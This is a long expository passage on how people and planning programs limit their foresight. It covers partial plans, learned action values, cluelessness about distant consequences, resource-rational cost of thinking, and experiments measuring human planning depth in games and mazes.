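value of adding a plan = expected value of the master plan with it − expected value of the master plan without it

Suppose new tyres cost $200 and would be worth $300 to a woman who kept her car. By itself, buying them is a good plan. But if she already plans to sell the car on Friday and the tyres would raise its price by only $50, buying them makes her master plan $150 worse.

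A planner cannot check every new plan against every old one. *Locally Global Planning* (Pollock, 2000) proposes that she judge plans and their interactions provisionally, so she can revise a judgment when she notices a conflict. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes decision-making as a process with no precise target and no end.

A person who makes only small improvements can get stuck. The worker who planned to stay in her job would reject training unless she also considered taking the apprenticeship afterwards.

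People sometimes find the best plan without surveying the alternatives. In one of Pollock's puzzles, a table holds 300 blocks, and pressing a block's button makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Each block removed earns $100 and each press costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. Given 300 presses, everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that they should press each button once. This gains an average of $53 a press, while a second press on the same button gains an average of only $2.50. None of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve the puzzle.

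The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason for making partial plans in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He argued that an intention is a commitment as well as a preference. Someone who has decided to visit Boston on Friday can move on to the narrower question of how to get there. She can dismiss an invitation to dinner in Chicago that evening without comparing it with the trip, and she will not normally reconsider the trip unless something important changes.

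Planning in stages can save a lot of work. The 16-hour day described earlier had 10¹⁶ possible paths. If a person settles the first eight hours and then plans the other eight, she has to examine only 10⁸ paths each time, or 200 million in all. But she may miss a better day in which the morning prepares for the afternoon. Bratman thought that a habit of not reconsidering plans can be reasonable even if reconsidering would sometimes have revealed a better option.

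How firmly to stick to a plan depends on how fast the world changes. In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this with simulated agents that earned points by reaching holes in a grid before the holes vanished. Agents that always finished their current plan did better when the grid changed slowly, while those that frequently reconsidered did better when it changed quickly.

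### Judging an act by how similar acts turned out

A person can also judge an act without planning, by recalling how similar acts have turned out. Reinforcement learning programs do this with action values, which are estimates of how well each kind of act turns out in each kind of situation. The programs adjust these estimates after each result, much as the worker adjusted her estimate for training.

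Suppose someone lends money to colleagues three times, with results worth −4, 2 and −6 to her. If her estimate of the value of lending starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new result, it becomes −2, then 0, then −3. When a fourth colleague asks, she can refuse without imagining what this colleague would do with the money. She may be wrong about this colleague, but her estimate reflects consequences she did not have to foresee.

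In *Models of morality* (2013), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett uses such values to explain some puzzling moral judgments. In one story, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a large man falls onto the track and stops it with his body. People are much less likely to approve of pushing him off a footbridge than of flipping a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, although the same people live and die in both cases. Crockett proposes that this is because children learn early that pushing and hitting lead to tears and punishment, but rarely learn this about flipping switches. Someone who has never seriously hurt anyone could learn these values by watching others, listening to parents, or imagining the results.

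Crockett suggests that people combine these learned values with a search through the consequences, and that they tend to stop searching when they reach something terrible. This could explain why people think it better to divert the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing than to drop him through a trapdoor in front of it. On the side track, the man's death and the rescue of the five are separate results of diverting the trolley, so a person who stops searching at the death still counts the five lives saved. In the trapdoor case, the man's death saves the five, so a person who stops there never reaches the rescue.

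Some earlier findings fit this proposal. For instance, stress makes people rely more on learned values and also makes them more likely to reject harming one person to save several. But Crockett did not test the explanation with a new experiment, and an older theory that automatic emotions make people reject such acts would also predict some of these findings.

Even if Crockett is right about the cause, people may be wrong to treat the two cases differently. The story specifies what will happen, so past experience with pushing people adds no evidence about the results. In real life, nobody can be sure that a man's body will stop a trolley, and the bad record of violence is relevant evidence. But that record includes only consequences that someone noticed, such as a friend crying after a child hits him, and nobody has learned what hitting leads to in 500 years.

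### Lenman on the far future

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism. Helping an elderly woman across the street may delay some drivers and change when they conceive children. Through their descendants, the delay could eventually affect whether a future dictator is born. Lenman argued that because we have no idea what most of the consequences of our acts will be, we have no idea which acts consequentialism requires. He thought that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide us.

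One reply is that we have no more reason to expect a dictator if we help the woman than if we do not. The unknown effects cancel out in the expected values, which leaves her safe crossing as the reason to help. Burch-Brown (2014) gives a statistical reply in *Clues for Consequentialists*, that we have good reason to think some patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Suppose that helping someone adds 1 to the good in the world, and that its distant effects average zero but have a standard deviation of 1,000. A single helpful act then has only a 50.04% chance of making the world better overall. If the effects are independent, a million such acts together have about an 84% chance.

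Both replies depend on the distant effects averaging out to zero. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that this is plausible when we have no evidence either way, as with the woman crossing the street. But a donor who pays for mosquito nets has some evidence about how saving lives will affect population size and how population size will affect later generations. The evidence conflicts, and the donor does not know how to weigh it. Greaves thinks everyday choices, such as how much to spend on clothes, can raise the same problem. If every net had even a slight bad effect in the long run, the harms from a million nets would add up instead of cancelling out.

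Others deny that our ignorance counts against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that this ignorance should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that we have to settle what matters before asking whether we can track it. These replies defend consequentialism as a standard, but they do not help a donor choose a charity.

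### Can it be rational to ignore the far future?

Thorstad and Mogensen ask what people should do if distant effects account for most of the expected value of most acts. For example, someone who gets up early has a tiny chance of writing a book that people study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*. If the distant effects of getting up matter most and she knows almost nothing about them, she may seem unable to choose rationally, or obliged to do years of research before deciding when to get up.

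A person who doesn't know the distant effects of her acts can't solve the problem with more research, because research also has unknown distant effects. If she used exact probabilities, her choice would depend on whether getting up early had a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people cannot tell such small numbers apart. She could use a range of probabilities instead, but it would have to be very wide. If an act only had to be best according to one probability in that range, she would be allowed to spend the day poisoning pigeons. Requiring it to be best according to all of them would rule out every act.

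Thorstad and Mogensen's solution is to separate what a person should do from how she should decide. They imagine Frank, who buys the shares with the highest expected utility because mysterious voices told him to. He makes the right choice by an irrational procedure. They think we can likewise recognise a rational procedure when we do not know which act is right, and give three examples:

- Someone giving away a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects of projects meant to improve the far future.
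- Someone giving away $500 should let a larger organisation decide if possible, and otherwise make a rough comparison.
- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly about the next few hours and gather no evidence.

One argument for rules of thumb is that careful thought takes effort, which a small decision may not justify. Another draws on the division of error into bias and variance. A model of the far future needs many inputs, including guesses about things like the speed of space travel, so it may be less accurate than a model that leaves the far future out.

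The forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions this defence by asking why rules that work well on a small scale should also work well over the very long run. It describes our untutored judgments about which procedures are effective as extremely unreliable at that scale, and argues that the trade-off between bias and variance is irrelevant if the model itself is wrong.

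The commuter shows why this objection is serious. We had to know her true average to say that she should ignore her first few trips, and she could check the advice by making more trips. A rule that ignores the far future has a bias equal to whatever it leaves out, and nobody has measured that. Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge that no one has observed the long-term effects of getting up early, or anything similar enough to test a model. Without such evidence, it is hard to show that a detailed model would do better than a simple rule, and equally hard to show that it would do worse. The lack of evidence also weakens their advice to the billionaire, whose detailed models nobody can test either.

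The argument for good-enough choices is most convincing for decisions like getting out of bed. Someone deciding whether to get up has no reason to think another procedure would do better, so it is hard to call her irrational for thinking only about her morning. That does not mean a world of people who choose this way will have a good future.

Lenman's problem is hardest for someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live. A person who cares mainly about her own life and the people she knows will live to see many of the results that matter to her, and she can change her rules if they work badly.

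## Treating foresight as a cost to be weighed

Someone giving away a billion dollars should think harder than someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Resource rationality offers a way to work out how much harder. Under this approach, a person should stop looking further ahead when the likely gain from another step is worth less than the time and effort it would take.

### How far to look

As an invented example, suppose looking d steps ahead improves a choice by 100 × (1 − 0.5ᵈ) and takes 2ᵈ of effort, measured in the same units. Each step closes half of the remaining gap between a choice made without looking ahead and the best one, and the effort doubles because every situation leads to two more.

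| Steps ahead | Gain | Cost | Net gain | Net gain, stakes ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 498 |
| 2 | 75 | 4 | 71 | 746 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 8 | 79.5 | 867 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 16 | 77.75 | 921.5 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 32 | 64.9 | 936.75 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 64 | 34.4 | 920.4 |

The best depth is three steps, because the third step adds 12.5 and costs 4, while the fourth adds 6.25 and costs 8. With ten times as much at stake, the best depth is five.

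The best number of steps to look ahead rises slowly with the stakes. Each step gains half as much as the one before and takes twice as much effort, so the stakes have to be four times higher to justify one more. Looking ten steps ahead would be best only if the stakes were over 5,000 times higher than in the first case. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead in a very important decision is therefore not necessarily careless.

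Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give a general version in *Resource-rational analysis*. They score a way of deciding by the expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of the thinking, which includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. In some settings where information is costly, satisficing gets the best score. The right amount of thought also depends on what a person values. Someone who values scientific knowledge above everything else may be right to spend thousands of hours on astrophysics, while someone who doesn't care about it may reasonably leave their misconceptions about the universe uncorrected.

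This formula comes from a more ambitious one. Lieder and Griffiths define the best mind for a given brain as the one it could support that has the highest expected utility over the person's life. Their utility function assigns values to whole life histories. So resource rationality keeps the full-consequence model, but uses it to rank ways of thinking instead of acts. To avoid optimising over a lifetime, Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and assess each decision separately. This works well for choosing a sandwich but is harder to apply to choosing a career, because a career's value depends on many later decisions.

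### The value of a computation

The table gives the gain from each step in advance, but a real person has to estimate it before she has done the thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace a method for this to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they could be expected to improve a decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the usual definition of the value of computation, or VOC:

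VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of the thinking

Here c is a computation and b is what the agent currently believes. Both terms allow for any further thinking that would be worthwhile after c. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a traveller can go back to a hotel that is worth 10 to her or try a new one, which is equally likely to be worth 18 or 0. The new hotel averages 9, so without further thought she would go back to the old one. If she can work out which value is right, with effort that subtracts 1 from her total, she will switch half the time and average 14 before subtracting the effort. The computation is worth 14 − 10 − 1 = 3. If the old hotel were worth 20, the same computation would be worth −1, because nothing she learned could change her choice.

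A simple rule is to judge each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that this rule tends to end deliberation too early. Suppose the new hotel is worth 18 if it is both quiet and near the beach, and 0 otherwise, and each feature has an even chance. Learning only that it is quiet, or only that it is near the beach, would raise its average value from 4.5 to 9. That is still below 10, so neither fact is worth finding out by itself. But if she checks the noise and then, only if the hotel is quiet, checks the beach, she gains 2 on average for an average cost of 1.5. The worker who turned down training because it began with a loss made the same mistake of judging a first step without counting the later steps it makes possible.

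Hay and colleagues also show that, under the best rule, the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the last example, perfect information would raise the traveller's average from 10 to 12, so if each computation costs 1, she should make no more than two on average.

On a particular occasion, though, she may be right to spend more on a decision than it is worth. Suppose arriving on time is worth 100. The train is on time half the time, and the bus is on time either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. She can check the bus's record, which costs 0.5 for each past day. The best rule is to keep checking until the numbers of punctual and late days differ by two. Whenever they are equal, she knows no more about the bus's reliability than when she began, so she has just as much reason to continue.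 About once in 650 such decisions, she will check at least 18 days and spend at least 9, although perfect information about the bus's reliability was worth only 8.3.

### Which branch to extend

A person can also look further along some branches than others. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, consider an agent that works out the first few steps of each plan and uses a learned value for everything after them. The learned value is uncertain. Looking one step further replaces part of it with something the agent can work out, and this is useful only if it might change which plan looks best:

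gain from extending a plan = expected value of the best plan after the step − value of the best plan now

Suppose a woman has three plans for an afternoon. If she thinks one step further, her estimate for each plan changes by a normally distributed amount, with the standard deviation given in the third column below.

| Plan | Present estimate | Likely change | Expected gain from another step |
|---|---|---|---|
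| A | 50 | 2 | 0.004 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 2.0 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 4.5 |

She should think further about plan C, although it looks the worst. Plan A will almost certainly stay close to 50, so more thought about it would rarely change her choice. But if she noticed that C involved a loss of 50, its estimate would fall to −20 and the gain from examining it further would drop to 0.1. Crockett suggested that people stop searching when they reach something terrible. Sezener and colleagues show that this could be a sensible way to save effort, although earlier researchers had treated it as a reflex.

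They take the cost of a step to be the reward the agent would normally earn in the time it takes. If a step takes three seconds and the woman usually earns 20 a minute, it costs 1, so plan C is worth examining. If she usually earns 100 a minute, it costs 5, and she should choose A without examining C.

The model also implies that planning should gradually shorten with practice, because planning further ahead improves decisions less as the learned values become more accurate. This could explain why the well-trained rats kept pressing the lever, but their learned values, however precise, were out of date. The formula works well only for an agent that knows how uncertain its own estimates are.

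A stranger limitation of the model's main version is that another step reduces uncertainty only because the learned value then applies further in the future, where discounting gives it less weight. Each step reduces the standard deviation by a tenth if γ is 0.9 but not at all if γ is 1, so an agent that cared equally about every future step would have no reason to look ahead. Sezener and colleagues recognise that distance can matter in other ways. In chess, for example, positions often become easier to judge as the game goes on.

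### Few options examined deeply

Sezener and colleagues' agent can change direction after each step. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, consider an agent that must decide in advance which possibilities to examine, as a funder might commit money to several vaccine projects before any has results. Every choice in the decision tree has endless options, but the agent can examine only a fixed number of situations. Each one it examines turns out good or bad, with values that average zero, and those it has not examined count as zero. The agent then takes the path with the highest total.

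If good and bad situations are equally likely and worth 1 and −1, the model gives these average totals for three ways of using the same budget:

| Situations examined | All at the first step | Two options at every step | Two options, then a single path from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 62 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 3.13 |
| 1,022 | 1.00 | 7.16 | 12.75 |

Examining 1,022 first steps is hardly better than examining six, because no first step is worth more than 1. An agent that examines the same number of steps can see nine steps ahead if it considers two options at every step, or 511 steps ahead if it follows two paths that don't branch. But an agent that examines only one path averages zero however far it looks, because it has nothing to compare the path with.

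Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that in most of the cases they studied, an agent that always followed two long paths lost only about 20% compared with the best policy of this kind. Exploring more paths less deeply did better when good situations were rare and the budget was small, and also under heavy discounting, since at γ = 0.5 rewards more than about two steps ahead count for little. They suggest that the success of the two-path strategy may explain why people often plan by imagining a few long episodes in detail.

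The result depends on the model's generous assumption that examining a situation 500 steps away is as informative as examining the next one. Someone planning a holiday can picture the first museum quite well but knows much less about what she will want to do on the tenth day. If forecasts became less reliable with distance, deep search would lose some of its advantage. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote also expect that an agent able to learn as it went along would do best with a somewhat broader search, though they think deep search would remain close to the best policy.

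### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how deeply to think also takes effort, so resource rationality faces the same endless regress as the act-utilitarian who first has to decide whether to calculate. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins with the apparent inconsistency of assuming that an agent with limited rationality chooses the best decision procedure. Having her choose a procedure for choosing procedures does not remove the inconsistency. Lin (2014) observes that in daily life people stop after finitely many levels, and takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop there.

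Lipman resolves the regress by following it through infinitely many levels and beyond. He argues that this produces a model of how the agent sees all her options, including every way of improving her view of them. Within that model, she must choose the option that looks best to her. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent chooses the best option as she perceives it. This defends the economists' models, but a person with one minute to spare cannot use it to work out when to stop deliberating.

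Lieder and Griffiths think people rarely have to solve this problem because evolution, learning and childhood development have already given them suitable habits of thought. In the example with the table, someone who always looked four steps ahead would gain 77.75, so she could gain at most another 1.75 by working out how far to look ahead. If that gain weren't worth the effort of working it out, she would do better to keep her habit.

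But someone who always looked one step ahead would lose 31.5 compared with the best depth. She needs experience of how similar decisions turned out to find out which kind of habit she has. This answer is therefore most plausible for choices people make often, as is Friedman's defence of economic models.

Even the first level can be harder than the original problem. Sezener and colleagues value each step separately, as if the agent would act immediately after it. But two steps together may be worth more than the sum of their values, as they were for the traveller who needed to know about both the noise and the beach. They report that finding the best set of steps for a fixed budget is NP-complete, as is checking a set of beliefs for consistency.

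Some cases are much easier. Suppose an agent must choose between an option of known value and one that succeeds with an unknown frequency, where success is worth 1 and all frequencies are equally likely. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the uncertain option at a cost of c per simulation. Hay and colleagues prove that the best rule uses at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

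Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that a serious theory of this kind must assume people always make the best trade-off between effort and accuracy, which they plainly do not. Lieder and Griffiths replied that always finding the best trade-off would be "even more computationally intractable than optimal decision-making itself". A resource-rational person will therefore sometimes act too hastily and sometimes think for too long, but her habits will do well on average in the situations they are adapted to. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for judging whether she thought enough about a particular decision. She may also be unable to tell which of her possible habits is best, just as Dr. Jill could not tell drug A from drug C.

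### Can the costs explain any behaviour?

A theorist who can choose the cost of thinking might make almost any choice look rational. In the example with the table, looking only one step ahead when 100 is at stake is best if thinking costs between 12.5 and 25 times the cost in the table. Other costs would make two, four or ten steps best, so how far someone looks ahead cannot alone show that she is using her resources well.

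The theorist can test the explanation by raising the stakes tenfold. For any cost in that range, the decision-maker should then look exactly three steps ahead. If she still looks only one step ahead, the explanation fails, unless there is independent evidence that her cost of thinking has risen.

Lieder and Griffiths say the method already requires this discipline, because researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. They agree with several critics that researchers do not yet have a principled way to identify those limits. Poor performance might come from a limit, a bad strategy or both. They present resource rationality mainly as a method for finding hypotheses about how people think, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

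In experiments on perception, participants earned rewards for a series of quick judgments, such as whether more dots were moving left or right. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen found that people gathered more evidence before answering than would have maximized their rewards. This counts against the common view that people think too little, and against the claim that the participants balanced speed and accuracy perfectly. A theorist could still defend the second claim by supposing that they disliked mistakes for their own sake, but would need separate evidence of that dislike.

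### Moral agreement with limited effort

Contractualism holds that people with different values should settle conflicts by principles they would agree to under fair conditions, but working out those principles can take more time and information than anyone has. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024) proposes that people approximate such agreements with methods that take less of both. An earlier test, *resource rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023), found that people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning as the stakes rose, while results for language models were mixed. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI systems choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit, measured as the product of each person's gain, minus the resources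 the method uses. The researchers gave four language models 240 cases, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator cannot be reached. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases, where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation, and models told to choose between the two methods came out in between. The researchers had decided the right answers themselves, using the ideal agreement as their standard, which gave simulated negotiation an advantage. *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* (Lloyd) objects that the theory of human judgment cannot easily explain what people think about animals and future generations. People who do not exist yet cannot negotiate, and they have nothing to offer in return for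 what others do for them now.

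## How far ahead people look in experiments

In theory, a person should look further ahead only while another step is worth the effort. Psychologists run experiments to find out how many steps ahead people actually look. They cannot observe this directly, so they usually compare a person's choices with those of computer programs that look a known number of steps ahead, and see which program's choices are the closest match.

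*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) illustrates how looking further ahead can help, using two imaginary players, Arthur and Merlin. Each starts at the bottom of a triangle of disks and moves up one row at a time, to the disk on the upper left or upper right, and collects that disk's points. The first disk on the left is worth 16 points and the first on the right is worth 64. Arthur looks one step ahead, so he takes the 64. The best disk he can then reach is worth 16, and he finishes with 80 points. Merlin looks two steps ahead and sees a disk worth 81 that he can reach only from the left. He takes the 16 first, which is 48 points less than Arthur's first disk, and finishes with 97.

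Arthur could also be impatient. If he saw the 81 but gave the second step less than about 74% of the weight of the first, he would still go right.

### Four rows of disks

In the experiment, the triangle had 12 rows and scrolled down a touchscreen, with up to seven rows visible at once. Disks were worth 1 to 81 points, and larger disks were worth more, so nobody had to memorise values. Only six people took part, and two of them had co-written the paper. After a day of practice, the participants worked through the same 100 triangles at a slow and a fast speed, with a small or a large penalty for missing a disk.

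Snider and colleagues described a strategy by two numbers: how many rows ahead a player looks, and how many steps she takes before making a new plan. They calculated what each strategy would score and looked for those that matched the participants' scores. At the slow speed, participants did about as well as a program that looked four rows ahead and replanned after every step, or one that looked five rows ahead but replanned only every three or four steps. At the fast speed, the matching programs looked two rows ahead if they replanned at every step, and three if they followed each plan to its end.

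This trade-off is roughly what we would expect if people can do only a fixed amount of work per step. The number of paths doubles with each row, and Snider and colleagues count the work of checking all of them as

work per step = (d + 1) × 2ᵈ ÷ r

where d is the number of rows and r is the number of steps between plans. Looking four rows ahead and replanning every time takes 5 × 16 = 80 operations. Looking five rows ahead takes 6 × 32 = 192, so a player who could manage only 80 per step would have to replan every two or three steps.

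There is an easier way to find the best path. Going left then right leads to the same disk as going right then left, so a player can keep the better of the two paths and forget the other, as in Bellman's method of solving a problem backwards. With this shortcut, a player who replans at every step needs 23 operations to look five rows ahead and 18 to look four, so she would have little reason to replan less often. The participants' scores fit the laborious method better. Participants took about a second per move, far too little time for 80 conscious sums. Snider and colleagues suggest that the visual system can take in many parts of the picture at once.

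The estimate of four rows depends on the method. Snider and colleagues also estimated depth using just the moves that only one search depth would have produced, more than 300 per participant, and found an average of 3.3 rows at the slow speed and 2.8 at the fast speed. Reaction times are a rough check, since participants began to move faster near the top of the triangle, at about the point where fewer rows remained than their estimated depth.

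They also had little to gain from looking further ahead. A program that looked five rows ahead whenever it could earned 90.0% of the available points. The best mixture of longer and shorter lookaheads earned 93.0%, and the worst of more than 46,000 mixtures still earned 86.4%. Looking further ahead sometimes led to a worse move, as it did for the tenant who chose badly by considering two months instead of one.

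### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied what people do when reaching a large gain means first taking a large loss. Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen, one of them lit. From each box, they could move the light to either of two others by pressing one of two keys. Every move had a fixed result: a gain of 140 pence, a gain of 20, a loss of 20 or a large loss. Once the volunteers had learned the layout, they started from random boxes and tried to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight (eight moves allow 256 sequences).

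The large loss was 140 pence for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the rest. When it was 140, there was always a sequence of moves that avoided the loss and earned at least as much as any that included it, so people who ignored everything beyond the loss didn't earn less as a result. When it was 100 or 70, they often earned less, because the gain of 140 could come right after the loss.

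In computer science, pruning means cutting off a branch of a search without examining the rest of it. Huys and colleagues modelled pruning in people as a chance, after each imagined move, of stopping and counting the rest of the sequence as zero. To use invented figures, a person might stop half the time after a large loss and a fifth of the time after any other move.

| Sequence | True total | Average total in her search |
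|---|---|---|
| Lose 70, then gain 140 | 70 | −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 |
| Gain 20, then lose 20 | 0 | 20 + 0.8 × (−20) = 4 |

She chooses the second sequence and earns nothing, when she could have earned 70.

A model in which people searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices. The best model predicted 91%. In that model, people could stop searching more often after a large loss, and could also be drawn towards boxes that had usually paid well, even when they had too few moves left to collect the gain. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

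Huys and colleagues found strong evidence of pruning even after allowing for the volunteers' dislike of losses. The volunteers treated a large loss as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good. They often accepted a loss of 70 at the start of a short sequence, but tended to miss the same opportunity when it came later in a longer one.

Volunteers pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it cost them nothing. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that predicts food, even when pecking keeps the food from coming. The comparison may be too strong, because each group had only 15 or 16 people and the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

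In the earlier experiment, volunteers with more symptoms of depression, all of them mild, pruned more after large losses. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task to 30 depressed and 31 healthy people and found no such link. Both groups pruned heavily and to a similar degree. But the large loss was always 140 pence, the size at which pruning had cost the earlier volunteers nothing. The 2022 experiment therefore supports the claim that people prune, but adds little evidence that they do so when it costs them money.

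### Experts at four-in-a-row

*Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* notes that the two-step task, a standard test of planning, requires only two steps of thought, and that a person can examine its whole decision tree. The task therefore cannot show whether someone would look five steps ahead in a larger problem.

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a board game with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. To estimate how people plan, they fitted a program to each player's moves. The program quickly scores each position by counting features such as three pieces in a line. It then extends the sequence of moves that looks best for both sides, ignores moves that look poor, and sometimes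 overlooks a feature, as a person might.

The planning depth is the length of the best line of play the program has found when it stops. It includes the opponent's replies, so a depth of six means three moves by each player. Most people's choices fit a depth between four and six.

The better the program imitates people, the more we can trust these figures. When 40 people played one another, the program predicted 41% of the moves that had not been used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. Thirty people who knew the game tried to tell human players from the program by watching short stretches of play, and were right only 55% of the time. In an eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the program also tended to examine the squares that players looked at.

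Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their skill rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app. Slower play did not explain the increase in either group.

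This seems to contradict the prediction of Sezener and colleagues that planning becomes shorter with practice. But a four-in-a-row player keeps meeting new positions, so she cannot rely on a remembered value for each one, as a rat pressing the same lever can. She can, however, learn to assess positions faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were better at reconstructing the relevant features of a board from memory. They suggest that perceiving these features more clearly lets a player examine more positions in the same time. Practice would then make each step of planning quicker, which is a reason to take more steps.

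The estimate of four to six moves is higher than players' own reports and some earlier findings. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons to treat it with caution. People probably plan the first few moves firmly and the rest only loosely, and the program often keeps searching after it has effectively settled on a move, which people are less likely to do. When the researchers added a rule that made the program stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, although it still increased with expertise.

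### Less time to think

Van Opheusden and colleagues also gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth rose with the time limit, by a little over half a move from 5 to 20 seconds. But people did not play better. According to the fitted program, they overlooked more features of the board when they had more time, and this cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

Mehdi Keramati and colleagues reported in 2016 that time pressure made people plan fewer steps ahead in a three-step task. Participants seemed to work out the early consequences and rely on learned values for the later ones.

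Planning for less time does not always make plans worse. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, people planned each route for about ten seconds on average, and for less when they got messages to hurry. Hurrying did not make their routes longer. The extra seconds may have added little in that task, so a shorter planning time is weak evidence that someone gave up something valuable.

### Judging a game before playing it

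In most of life, people get less practice than 100 games on a phone would give them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variations on noughts and crosses, with different boards, rules and ways of winning. Almost all were new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and judged how likely each player was to win.

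Collins and colleagues explain these judgments with a program that plays about six imaginary games against itself and bases its judgment on the results. Before each move, it looks only one step ahead, checking whether the move would help its own side or block the other. The program accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgments, about as much as any program could have explained given how much people disagreed. A program that looked about five moves ahead and assessed positions in a more sophisticated way accounted for only 65%.

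Each imaginary game could continue to the end, so the program simulates a long series of events, even though it chooses each move with little calculation. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote's idea of planning with a few long paths was similar. The planning depths in these studies measure how many steps someone examines before choosing a move, not how far into the future she imagines, so they don't show that people thought only one move ahead.

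The lower estimate is compatible with the finding that four-in-a-row players look four to six moves ahead. Those players had to choose good moves, and many had played for hours. A person deciding whether a game would be fair needs only a rough idea of how it would go.

### Making the search visible

Most of these studies infer people's mental search from their final choices. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, recorded more of the search directly. They asked 915 people to find a winning move in a game like four-in-a-row, and let them try out moves for both sides on a practice board before answering.

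A standard search algorithm examined 49 moves to solve the easiest problem and 97,098 to solve the hardest. People tried between 21 and 40 moves on average and did not clearly try more on the harder problems. Yet the share who found the right answer fell only by a factor of two or three as the number of moves the algorithm examined rose about 2,000-fold.

To do this well with so few moves, people must have ignored most of the possibilities. They concentrated on promising squares, especially those on lines that passed through the piece they had just placed. Amir and colleagues call this focus on lines through the last piece a "shutter". People with a narrower shutter were more likely to miss a winning move by the opponent, but in simulations a narrow shutter was still the best strategy under most of the conditions tested.

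The recorded moves omit anything people worked out in their heads. Amir and colleagues also note that some participants, who were paid online workers, may have stopped early to finish the job. This could explain why people did not search longer on hard problems, but not which moves they chose to try.

In another kind of experiment, people click on places in a branching map to see what each is worth before choosing a route. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and reports that people weighed the reward against what they had to give up to find out, using a variety of nearly optimal strategies. In one version, where each click brought a three-second wait, participants earned on average 0.92 points less than the highest expected score for the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random.

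People also changed the direction of their search to suit the map. When the large gains and losses came at the start of each route, they tended to check the first place on several routes. When the large gains and losses came at the end, they tended to follow one route all the way before trying another, and if they could click anywhere, they often checked the far end first. When near and far places were equally informative, they usually looked at the near ones first, though the best strategy did not require this.

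### Puzzles that need more foresight

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* tested whether the same person looks further ahead when a problem requires it, using puzzles in which people collected gems. Some puzzles could be solved by looking one step ahead, while others required as many as eight. The researchers took the gems people collected before they first turned back and compared them with the plans of eight programs, which looked from one to eight steps ahead. In each group of puzzles, the program that most often fit best was the one that looked just far enough ahead to solve them.

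This is the clearest evidence that people do not have one fixed planning depth, but it does not show how they knew when to stop. They may have judged the difficulty in advance, or they may have kept looking until they found a route that worked, which would be a form of satisficing.

Kryven and colleagues found less complete adaptation in their own experiments, in which people searched mazes for a hidden exit. A searcher should compare the rooms by the average number of steps she will need if she visits each one first:

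cost of a room = steps to the room + p × steps from there to the exit + γ × (1 − p) × cost of the best next room

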